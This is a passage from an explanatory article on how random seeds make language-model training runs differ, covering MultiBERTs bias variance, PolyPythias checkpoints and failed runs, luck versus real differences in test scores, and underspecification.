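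| Seed C, before | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Seed C, after | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Average accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.67, so $\hat\delta$ is 0.17. The design is paired, so each draw uses the same seeds and questions before and after the extra training. Suppose the first draw gives seeds A, C and C and questions 1, 2, 4 and 4. Before the extra training, A gets all four questions right and C gets three, so the average is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3, or 0.83. Afterwards A still gets all four and C gets two, so the average is 0.67. The difference is −0.17, so in this draw the extra training appears to do harm. Another draw, with seeds B, B and C and questions 1, 3, 3 and 4, gives a difference of +0.25.

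This example is small enough to check every possible draw. There are 27 ways to draw the seeds and 256 ways to draw the questions, which makes 6,912 combinations. The difference is negative in 975 of them, so the p-value is about 0.14.

If we kept the four questions fixed and resampled only the seeds, the difference would never be negative, because no model did worse on the full test, and the p-value would be zero. Four questions are too few to justify that much confidence, since the whole improvement for seeds A and B comes from question 3.

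Pairing removes the noise that comes from drawing different models before and after training. If we ignored pairing in the table, we might draw A, A and C for the models before training and B, C and C for the models after it. The averages on the full test would then be 0.67 and 0.50, an apparent loss of 0.17, although none of the three models got worse.

### The gender-bias study

Sellam and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in coreference, the task of working out who a pronoun refers to. In "The engineer told the client that she would be late", a biased system might be less likely to link the pronoun to the engineer than if it were "he".

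The researchers kept each BERT model's weights fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it to match pronouns with people. They trained five classifiers for each BERT to allow for chance in the classifier. They tested the systems on Winogender, which has 720 template sentences covering 60 occupations, each with male, female and neutral pronouns. For each occupation they calculated how strongly the system favoured one gender, then correlated these 60 numbers with US labour statistics on who holds each job. The correlation shows how closely the system's preferences follow the real gender balance of occupations, from near zero (not at all) to near one (closely).

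Accuracy was nearly the same for every pretraining seed, at 62.6 ± 1.2%, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Similarly, runs in the CESM ensemble have nearly the same global temperature but different regional trends.

The researchers then tried to reduce the bias by training on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she" and similar pronouns. In the first version, they trained each of the 25 finished models for another 50,000 steps on the swapped text, which added only 2.5% to its training. The comparison was paired because each new model came from one of the old ones. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). The 0.4-point drop in accuracy was not significant.

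In the second version, they trained 25 more models from scratch on swapped text, again for two million steps each. The average correlation was 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models given only the extra steps. This further drop of 0.064 had a p-value of 0.132. (The 0.256 differs from the 0.261 above because it comes from a separate set of random draws.)

| What the analysis resampled | p-value for the further drop |
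|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds gives strong evidence that full retraining reduces bias further, but only for these 60 occupations. For a claim about occupations in general, the choice of occupations is another source of chance variation, and here it was larger than the variation between seeds. The p-value is 0.053 even if variation between seeds is ignored, so training another 25 models would probably not have settled the question, and a longer list of occupations would have helped more.

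Full retraining may still help. The estimated improvement is a quarter of the remaining correlation, but the data are too noisy to tell whether it is real. The models trained from scratch on swapped text had 20 hidden words per sequence, while the original 25 had up to 80, so some of the difference between the two versions could come from this change rather than from the swapped text.

The opposite mistake, resampling the test cases while treating the seeds as exact, can also make noise look like a real effect. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on long-running records from people and households, estimates a difference of 0.0037 in one comparison. When the researchers averaged over their five seeds and resampled only the households, the 95% interval ran from 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. When they also resampled the seeds, it ran from −0.0031 to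 0.0128, and they reported no effect.

### How a single checkpoint could have misled

Suppose a research group compared only two BERT models, an ordinary one and one with extra training on swapped text. If the two came from different pretraining seeds, the difference between seeds could easily hide the effect of the swapped text.

In a follow-up with 25 classifiers per model, Sellam and colleagues measured an average bias correlation of 0.368 for pretraining seed 0 and 0.571 for seed 1. That gap of 0.203 is larger than the average reduction from the extra training with swapped pronouns. If the training had lowered seed 1's correlation by the average amount, the result would have been about 0.41, still higher than seed 0's without the training. A group that compared those two models would have concluded that swapping pronouns makes bias worse.

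Using the same checkpoint before and after the extra training avoids this error. However, the size of the benefit also varied between seeds, and the correlation clearly fell for most but not all of them. A single before-and-after comparison would therefore still be a poor estimate of the method's average effect.

### How much of the spread comes from pretraining

Part of the range from 0.1 to 0.7 comes from the classifiers, since each classifier was also a random draw. To check how large this part was, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each pretraining seed, and these averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. They then averaged random groups of five scores, regardless of seed. These averages should have varied just as much if the pretraining seed made no difference, but their standard deviation was only 0.05.

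These two numbers give a rough split of the variance. Let $P$ be the variance due to pretraining and $C$ the variance due to the classifier. Averaging five classifiers on one BERT reduces only the classifier part, whereas averaging five random scores reduces both:

$$P + \frac{C}{5} \approx 0.11^2, \qquad \frac{P + C}{5} \approx 0.05^2$$

Solving these gives $P \approx 0.012$ and $C \approx 0.0005$, which would make pretraining responsible for nearly all the variance. But the published figures are rounded, and the rounding alone would allow pretraining's share to be as low as two thirds.

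The pretraining seed mattered less on ordinary language tests. Knopov and Shvai split the variance of 125 fine-tuned models, five for each pretraining seed. The pretraining seed accounted for 38% of the variance on MNLI and on the film reviews, but only 13% on RTE, and the fine-tuning seed accounted for the rest. This is probably because fine-tuning for these tests changes all of BERT's weights, while the coreference study left them fixed and trained only a small addition. Repeating only the last stage of training can therefore capture most of the variation on tests like these but miss most of it in a setup like the coreference study's.

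Bias also differs between seeds when there is no added classifier. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, gave BERT sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank. They did this for five of the pretraining runs, averaging each profession's score over the second half of training. The scores from any two runs had a correlation of only about 0.6, so the professions that score as most male or female often differ between two BERTs trained by the same recipe. Tang and Jiang caution that these scores do not directly predict how biased a model will be in an application.

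Winogender is limited by its small number of occupations (60), as the p-values above show, and by its use of templated sentences. The proof behind the Multi-Bootstrap also assumes that the score is a plain average over test examples, so it does not cover the correlation used here. Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for most scores that are not plain averages, but they did not prove it.

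### Was the original BERT typical?

On most standard tests, the original checkpoint scored within the range of the 25 new models. But it scored higher than all of them at recognising duplicate questions and lower than all of them at answering questions about a passage of text. On SQuAD 2.0, one such passage test, Sellam and colleagues estimated that the new models' average score was 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points higher than the original's.

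Differences in training, as well as chance, could explain why the new models' scores differed from the original's. Google trained the original for one million steps, mostly on shorter sequences, and its exact training text was no longer available. Sellam and colleagues tested the effect of training length using five of their runs that had checkpoints at both one and two million steps. The second million steps raised MNLI accuracy by 0.7 points (p < 0.001), but they found no significant change on RTE or a paraphrase test. At one million steps, the new models matched the original on the passage tests but scored lower on the other standard tests, so neither training length reproduced all of the original's scores.

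The 25 new runs show how much results vary under the new recipe, but the old recipe, like the real climate, has only one known outcome, so nobody can say how much of the remaining difference is due to luck.

### Later uses of the suite

Because the models are public, other researchers have studied variation between seeds without having to train the models themselves. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, compared how all 25 models represent sentences internally. They trained a separate network to translate one model's representations into another's, and found that the early layers are generally more alike across seeds than the later ones.

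Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, used five of the models to test whether reordering neurons lowers the loss barrier between two networks. Reordering did not lower it in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, but Verma and Elbayad used models with different starting weights and designed a neuron-matching method specifically for transformers. Matching neurons before averaging two models' weights equally cut the resulting model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, almost sevenfold. A large barrier remained, and the average correlation between matched neurons was no higher than 0.3.

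The intermediate checkpoints have shown that runs can differ even when their loss curves are similar. In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023), the pretraining loss fell at about the same rate in all five runs, but the model's average weight moved in one direction in two runs and in the opposite direction in the other three, before ending near the same value in all five.

The first of these checkpoints, though, is at step 20,000, which is 1% of the way through training. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023), which tracked when BERT acquires different kinds of linguistic information, found that performance on many tasks had already levelled off by then. Studying the earlier steps required training new models. In the image experiments of Kwok and colleagues, sensitivity to small changes had already dropped sharply after 0.5% of training. If BERT behaves similarly, the released checkpoints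 miss much of the period in which the runs separate.

All 25 models also share the same training recipe and size, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues later repeated the experiment with text-generating models of five sizes.

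## What did fifty Pythia training runs show?

Pythia is a family of language models that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released in 2023 so that researchers could study how models change during training. Pythia models predict the next token, like the models behind today's chatbots and unlike BERT. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more models at each of five Pythia sizes, bringing the total, with the originals, to ten runs per size and fifty in all.

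### The design

PolyPythias covers five model sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, while the Pythia family goes up to 12 billion. Every run trains for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Each run has 154 checkpoints, so the 45 new runs added about 7,000. Eleven of the 154 come from the first 512 steps, which lets researchers study the early period that the MultiBERTs checkpoints miss.

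Changing the seed changes both the order of the training sequences and what each one contains. Documents vary in length, but every sequence must have 2,048 tokens, so the training software shuffles the documents, joins them end to end, cuts the result every 2,048 tokens and shuffles the pieces. Suppose a sequence starts with document A, which has 1,500 tokens, followed by document B, which has 1,000. The sequence contains all of A and the first 548 tokens of B. If B came first, it would contain all of B and the first 1,048 tokens of A. If the software had shuffled only the finished pieces, all the runs would have shared the same sequences in different orders, much as the first 30 CESM members share one ocean state.

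### The models meant to separate weights from data order

Van der Wal and colleagues also released six extra 160M models. Three "data-seed" models were supposed to differ from the original Pythia-160M only in their data order, and three "weight-seed" models only in their starting weights. Several researchers have since used them to compare the two effects.

Despite their name, the three weight-seed models did not train from new random weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared the released checkpoints and found that these models had new random weights at step 0 but exactly the original model's weights at step 1, so something had apparently reset them. The finished models confirm this. Some rows of the weight table belong to tokens that never occur in the data, so training shrinks these rows without changing their direction. In all three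 finished models, these rows still point the same way as in the original's starting weights.

The data order also matched the original's. Tang and colleagues found only one difference, in the optimiser. It had apparently computed its first gradient (the direction of the first weight change) from the discarded weights, and it kept that gradient in its running averages after the reset. By the end of training, the three models were still about as far from the original as the models with a different data order. The mistake was therefore an accidental perturbation experiment over a full pretraining run. Its result agrees with the finding of Liu and colleagues that disturbing only the optimiser's averages can make two copies of a model diverge.

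The data-seed models do share the original's starting weights. But their data orders differ from those of the ordinary runs with the same seed numbers, so researchers cannot pair them up either. The suite's documentation had implied that the orders matched.

Tang and colleagues trained replacements with properly different starting weights, and also retrained the original with its own seed and the same version of the training software. They used 8 GPUs instead of 32, which changes the order in which they add numbers. A second retraining used a newer version of the software, which turned out to lower the learning rate on a different schedule even though the settings were nominally the same. In climate terms, the second retraining was a different model rather than another ensemble member.

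Their own subject was subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference from data that seem unrelated to it. They trained a "teacher" model to favour an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student often came to favour the same animal. They counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference:

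| What teacher and student share | Students above every comparison student |
|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% |
| Starting weights only | 47% |
| Data order only | 16% |
| Neither | 19% |

Sharing starting weights still made a difference after 143,000 steps, while sharing a data order made no visible difference here. However, in OLMo models, which are from another family, sharing starting weights gave no such advantage. The original Pythia-160M was also retrained with the same seed and software on different hardware. The preference transferred between the original and the retrained model only about as well as between models with different data orders, so by this measure they were different models.

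Even with a correct set of weight-seed and data-seed models, the effects of starting weights and data order might not be separable. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined ten sets of starting weights with ten data orders. A seed's original score barely predicted how well its weights performed with other data orders, or how well its data order performed with other weights. Each combination had only one run, though, so noise from other sources may explain part of this result.

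### Similar scores, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues tested every checkpoint on science questions, everyday physics, word prediction and other tasks. Average accuracy rose along much the same curve for nearly all seeds at a given model size. Scores began to rise above chance around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and most of the improvement came between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

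The models agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each model picked each option at the same overall rate but independently of the other model. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

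Suppose two models answer 100 questions with two options each. Each model gets 70 right and chooses the first option 50 times, and they give the same answer to 76 questions. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.52. The models are equally accurate but disagree on 24 questions, of which each gets 12 right.

Kappa between PolyPythias seeds was typically about 0.5, close to this example. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models agree on 62.5% of questions. Some of the disagreement is probably due to the models' small size, because answers that are close to random guesses will often differ between models.

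High agreement between seeds doesn't show that the models have learned anything, because agreement was highest near the start of training, when the models performed worst. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that all the models at first chose the same wrong answers. Agreement then fell as the models learned and stayed roughly level for the rest of training.

### Comparing predictions token by token

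An answer to a multiple-choice question hides how confident the model was. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full list of probabilities that each model gives for the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two models $p$ and $q$ in one context is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

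The sum runs over all possible next tokens $s$, and the divergence is zero only if the two models' probabilities are identical. If one model gives "mat" 80% and "floor" 20%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09 with natural logarithms. Both models would answer "mat", so kappa would count this as agreement.

They averaged this over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on, and found four phases:

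| Steps | Difference between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Small and steady | Every token about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Tokens by their overall frequency |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Tokens increasingly based on context |
| 2,000 onwards | Falls slowly in larger models | Tokens based on context, with better use of earlier text |

The second phase helps explain the high early agreement on test questions. Word frequencies are nearly the same in any large sample of the data, so the models from every seed learn them quickly and make the same predictions. In the third phase, the models get better at predicting text but become less alike, presumably because the model from each seed learns different patterns first.

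In the last phase, larger models become more alike again, and do so faster than smaller ones, while the smallest end training about as far apart as they began. In the CESM ensemble, by contrast, the daily weather in two members stays unrelated once they have diverged. Training runs can reconverge because they all keep adjusting towards the same body of text. A model that matched the text perfectly would give the same probabilities whatever its seed, and larger models can come closer to that.

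Fehlauer and colleagues used all five PolyPythias sizes but only seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. At 410M, these include seed 3, one of two runs that went badly wrong. A failed run should raise the average divergence, so the 410M models would probably have reconverged more clearly without it. The first three phases fall almost entirely within the warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising, so a different warm-up might shift them. The researchers found a similar pattern on a grammar test. MultiBERTs lacks early checkpoints, so they could check only the last two phases there, which looked the same.

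The differences are largest for rare words and for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and smallest for common words like "the". On rare tokens, the finished models differ more than they did before training.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, had already found much of this pattern in five runs of a different model, with 124 million weights. They tracked the surprisal of one million tokens through training, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave a token. Surprisals from different runs had a correlation above 0.95 from step 1,000 onwards. The runs were most alike when they were predicting word frequencies, then diverged slightly, then became more alike until the end of training.

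Fehlauer and colleagues object that such correlations can hide real differences. Two models that rank all tokens in the same order, but with very different confidence, would correlate almost perfectly. So the same pair of models can have a correlation of 0.95 and a large divergence.

The curves for individual tokens give stronger evidence that runs resemble each other. Some tokens became easier to predict, then harder, then easier again, and a token's curve often rose and fell at similar points in all five runs. A typical token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in a second run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Because each run had its own starting weights and data order, these shared swings cannot come from the particular text a model was reading at the time. They come from the training recipe the runs share, so they resemble a climate ensemble's forced response,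 which can also rise and fall.

The random seed generally mattered more for rare tokens than for common ones. But token frequency explained only about a fifth of the differences in variability between tokens. Together, all the text features that Chang and colleagues tried explained 28%, so for most tokens nobody can yet predict how much the seed will matter.

### The two failed runs

At 410M parameters, the runs with seeds 3 and 4 had sudden jumps in the loss and finished with poor test scores. None of the 40 runs at smaller sizes was an outlier by van der Wal and colleagues' test.

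Both failures occurred in the 410M group, but this is only weak evidence that larger models fail more often. If two failures fell at random among fifty runs, both would land in the 410M group with probability (10/50) × (9/49), or 3.7%. But that group stands out only because the failures happened there, and the chance that both would land in the same group, whichever it was, is 18%. Two failures in ten runs are also compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

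The failed runs also show a limit of averaging. Van der Wal and colleagues converted each run's accuracy on four tests into z-scores, which measure its distance from the ten-run average in standard deviations, and then averaged the four scores. The ten-run average is therefore zero. The eight healthy runs all score about 0.4, while seed 3 scores about −0.6 and seed 4 about −2.8. The average doesn't describe any of the models, because it is worse than every healthy run and better than both failures.

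### Training maps

Van der Wal and colleagues also asked whether the weights themselves show that a run is going wrong. They used training maps, a method from the earlier work on MultiBERTs checkpoints in *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*. It works as follows:

1. At each checkpoint, compute 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and how much they vary.
2. Fit a hidden Markov model to these statistics. This assumes that a run is always in one of a few unseen states, that each state has its own typical statistics, and that the run moves between states with certain probabilities. The researchers used five states.
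3. Assign every checkpoint to its most plausible state. The sequence of states is the run's training map.
4. Count how many checkpoints the run spends in each state.

A 31M run typically changes state around steps 7,000, 42,000, 69,000 and 104,000. A run that changed at exactly those steps would have 17, 35, 27, 35 and 40 of its 154 checkpoints in successive states.

In healthy runs, the states followed one another in order, at similar times for most runs of the same model size. The method would also divide a slow, steady drift into five states, so this does not prove that training has five stages. The two failed runs both entered the third state early, never made the normal move to the fourth, and later returned to an earlier state. The first signs of trouble appeared well before their test scores fell.

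The researchers then tried to predict 410M performance from maps fitted to smaller models. For example, they fitted the hidden Markov model to the ten 31M runs, used it to assign states to the 410M checkpoints, and related the state counts to the 410M test scores by linear regression. The regression's $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores it accounts for, was above 0.9 with the 31M, 70M and 160M maps.

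The paper lists one number per seed for each regression and calls these numbers coefficients. They must actually be the fitted scores of the ten runs, because they add up to zero and their squares reproduce the reported $R^2$.

| Maps fitted to | $R^2$ | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | The other eight seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.18 | −1.12 | −0.21 | 0.01 to 0.39 |
| 31M | 0.97 | −0.56 | −2.78 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
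| 70M | 0.97 | −0.60 | −2.75 | 0.19 to 0.67 |
| 160M | 0.96 | −0.58 | −2.74 | 0.25 to 0.69 |
| 410M | 0.99 | −0.57 | −2.80 | 0.29 to 0.49 |

This result depends mostly on seed 4, whose score of about −2.8 is close to the most extreme value possible with ten runs. If the 410M row is taken as the true scores, a rule that singled out seed 4 and gave the other nine runs one common score would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.91. A rule that singled out both failed runs and gave the other eight one common score would reach more than 0.99.

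The maps don't seem to distinguish between the eight healthy runs either. Seed 2 has the highest fitted score of the eight with the 160M maps, but the second lowest with the 410M maps. If the maps of small models carried information about which healthy run would do best, the two rankings should be more alike.

The regression is also very flexible for so little data. Its five counts have a fixed total, so only four can vary independently. With ten data points, four quantities unrelated to the scores would still produce an average $R^2$ of 4/9, or 0.44. "Predict" also overstates the result, because although the states came from smaller models, the researchers fitted the regression to the same ten 410M scores it was supposed to predict.

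The method also gives little warning. The regression failed when the researchers used only the early part of each 410M run. It needed at least the first 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of training.

The results do support a narrower but interesting finding, that a method fitted only to healthy 31M runs still identifies the weight statistics of the failed 410M runs as abnormal. Showing that this can predict failures would require fitting the whole procedure on one set of runs and testing it on new ones, early enough in training for the predictions to be useful.

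### Studies that have used the suite

Other researchers have looked for differences between runs that overall accuracy does not show. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examines attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads specialise in looking at the token immediately before. These heads appeared at similar times in training across Pythia seeds, but in different places in the network. In the 14M models, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4. A researcher who finds such a head in one model can therefore expect to find one in another seed, but not necessarily in the same place.

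Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured which texts moved a model's weights closest to their final values. Literature contributed more early in training, and scientific and technical text contributed more later. The pattern held across the 160M and 410M seeds they examined, except for the failed seed 3. They also concluded that data order may matter somewhat more than starting weights, because the three weight-seed models behaved so similarly. But those models have the same starting weights and data order as the original, so the comparison cannot support that conclusion.

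*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested all ten 410M runs for social stereotypes. One of the tests, a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, measures the share of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence. The overall scores were close, with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points and a gap of 3.94 points between the highest and lowest runs. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the gap was 19.44 points.

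Yahia and colleagues take this as a sign that overall scores can hide large differences in particular kinds of bias. But the small size of the category explains most of this difference. Only 72 of the revised test's 1,677 pairs concern physical appearance, so 19.44 points is a difference of 14 pairs. If a seed's effects on different pairs are independent, the gap should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. With about 23 times fewer pairs, it would be 4.8 times as wide, or 19 points, almost exactly what they found. So the seed need not affect stereotypes about appearance more than other stereotypes.

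The seed with the most neutral score on CrowS-Pairs was not the most neutral on a second test, and the ranking of seeds kept changing during training. A developer who trained ten models and kept the one that looked least biased on one test would therefore have little reason to expect it to be the least biased on others.

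## When is the variation harmless, and when do runs really differ?

Training runs that use the same recipe rarely get exactly the same test score, and the higher-scoring models may be better or just luckier. Jordan argues that in ordinary, stable training, almost all of the difference is luck with the particular test questions. But other studies have found that models with nearly identical test scores can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

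### Lucky seeds

Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best seeds gave over 95% accuracy, with over 10% fewer errors than average.

To find out whether those seeds had produced better classifiers, Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. A better run should do well on both. But the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Picking the best of many seeds would have raised the published score without improving the classifier.

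The same independence holds for individual pictures. In one pair of test pictures, 36.2% of runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs (0.362 × 0.607) would classify both correctly, and 21.83% did. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test pictures, only five deviated from independence by 2 percentage points or more.

If errors are independent, the spread of test scores follows from simple arithmetic. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify picture $i$. A run's score on $n$ pictures then behaves like the average of $n$ coin flips, each with its own bias, and its variance is

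$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, slightly below the measured 0.149. The excess reflects how much the runs really differ. Jordan proves that subtracting the coin-flip variance from the measured variance and multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ gives an unbiased estimate of the variance that would remain on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. For these runs, the corresponding standard deviation is 0.033 points, so they are equally good for most purposes.

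### Why the scores have to vary

Jordan's second argument starts from a property that Jiang and colleagues discovered in 2021. Of the pictures that between 30% and 40% of runs label "cat", roughly 30% to 40% show cats. A recipe with this property is calibrated, meaning that the share of runs that give an answer matches the chance that the answer is right.

Suppose there are only two categories, "cat" and "not cat", and a share $q$ of runs answers "cat" for each picture in some group. By calibration, a share $q$ of those pictures are cats. A randomly chosen run is wrong if it answers "cat" for a picture of something else, with probability $q(1-q)$, or "not cat" for a cat, with probability $(1-q)q$. The error rate is therefore $2q(1-q)$. For any one picture, the variance between runs is $q(1-q)$, which is exactly half of that. Averaging over $n$ pictures with independent errors gives

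$$\text{variance of the test score} \approx \frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

With 10,000 pictures and an error rate of 5%, the standard deviation is 0.16 points. Jordan checked the formula on the 511 tasks created by dividing the ten picture categories into two groups in every possible way, and it accounted for 99.6% of the differences between tasks. With $k$ categories and $n$ pictures, the variance is at least the error rate divided by $nk$.

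A calibrated recipe that makes errors must therefore vary between runs, because if its runs always agreed, calibration would require their answer to be right every time.

### Unstable training

These results depend on long, stable training. After only 4 passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and Jordan estimates that real differences between the classifiers would produce a standard deviation of 0.52 on their own. At that stage, runs that did well on one half of the test pictures also tended to do well on the other half.

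Some fine-tuning is unstable too. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller size, the test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation from real differences between the models was only 0.21. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Repeating the fine-tuning and keeping the best result could therefore produce a better model with the larger BERT, but with the smaller one it would mostly select for lucky test scores.

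### A hundred BERTs with nearly the same score

Before Jordan's work, other researchers had seen large differences between runs with similar scores on standard tests. In 2018, Weber and colleagues trained 50 small networks to replace symbols in sequences. All scored above 99% on sequences like those in training, but their scores on one set of different sequences ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. The task was artificial, and its designers had deliberately left certain examples out of the training data.

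McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found the same effect with ordinary text. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

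They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that reveals whether a model relies on shared words. Its examples are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ in kind from the training examples. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the models, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would give 50%.

Jordan's coin-flip reasoning helps separate luck from real differences. On MNLI, two models disagree on 6.9% of questions, so the average of $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ can be at most half of that. With 9,815 questions, independent errors would give a standard deviation of up to 0.19 points and a range of up to about 0.9 points among 100 runs. The actual range was 1.2 points, so luck could explain most of it. There are only 1,000 swapped sentences, so independent errors could produce a standard deviation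 of up to 1.6 points, but this would account for less than 1% of the variance McCoy and colleagues measured.

The same figures limit Jordan's second argument. In a calibrated recipe, two runs disagree about as often as one run errs. These BERTs got about 16% of questions wrong but disagreed on only 6.9%. All 100 models missed the same 526 questions, some of which arguably have incorrect answers in the dataset. Calibration is an empirical pattern that some recipes don't follow, so the simple formula for the variance will not fit every language model.

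The models' results were fairly consistent in five of the six main categories of unfamiliar sentences in HANS. Almost every model failed on passive sentences such as "The student was stopped by the doctor", which does not imply that the student stopped the doctor. The best of the 100 models got 4% of these right.

The variable category contains the swapped sentences and other pairs with the same words in a different order. Accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard deviation would have been about 25 points if the scores had formed two tight groups at the ends of that range, so they were spread out more evenly. Even so, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models with high and low scores on such pairs lie in two separate basins.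 The random order of examples during fine-tuning was apparently enough to send the same BERT into either basin.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable, although they may behave differently in use. One way to look for underspecification is to retrain with new seeds and compare the models on tests outside the training domain.

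One of their examples is a model of an epidemic. If $S$ is the share of people who can still catch the disease and $I$ the share who are infected, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone can catch the disease, so $S$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The early case counts reveal only this difference, and many pairs of $\beta$ and $D$ fit them equally well.

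Suppose infections grow by 10% a day. One fit has people infectious for $D = 5$ days with a transmission rate of $\beta = 0.3$ per day, and another has $D = 20$ and $\beta = 0.15$. Both give a growth rate of $\beta - 1/D = 0.1$, so both match the early data. With the reproduction number $R = \beta D$, the share of people infected at the peak is $1 - (1 + \ln R)/R$, which is 6% for the first fit and 30% for the second. More early case counts would not help much to choose between them, but measuring $D$ separately would.

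A very small network shows how the seed can determine this choice. Suppose it predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and in all the training data the two inputs are equal and the correct answer is their common value. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fit perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). The two runs make identical predictions whenever the inputs are equal, but given $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first outputs 0.7 and the second 0.2.

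The 25 MultiBERTs, with similar accuracy but very different gender bias, fit the definition too.

### Runs that either learn a rule or do not

On most tests, scores improve gradually as large models grow, but on some they stay near zero up to a certain size and then jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) relate these jumps to differences between seeds. They propose that some runs learn the ability being tested and others do not, and that the chance of learning it rises gradually with size. Two other explanations in this long-running dispute are that the ability becomes learnable only at that size, and that the jump is an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is almost right.

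To test this, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then evaluated them on 40-digit numbers. They varied either the number of layers or the width of the network, and used 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the results were bimodal, with one group of runs reaching high accuracy and another low accuracy.

All-or-nothing scoring could have created the two groups, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. So Zhao and colleagues also found the highest loss on any single token in each answer, which has no threshold, and averaged it over the answers. The runs still fell into two groups by this measure.

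A grammar experiment shows more clearly what separates the groups. The researchers trained small language models to turn statements into questions. A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules gave the same question for every statement the models learned to convert. For example, "The dog does chase the cats that can swim" becomes "Does the dog chase the cats that can swim?" under either rule. The rules give different questions for "The dog that can swim does bark". The main-clause rule correctly gives "Does the dog that can swim bark?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Can the dog that swim does bark?".

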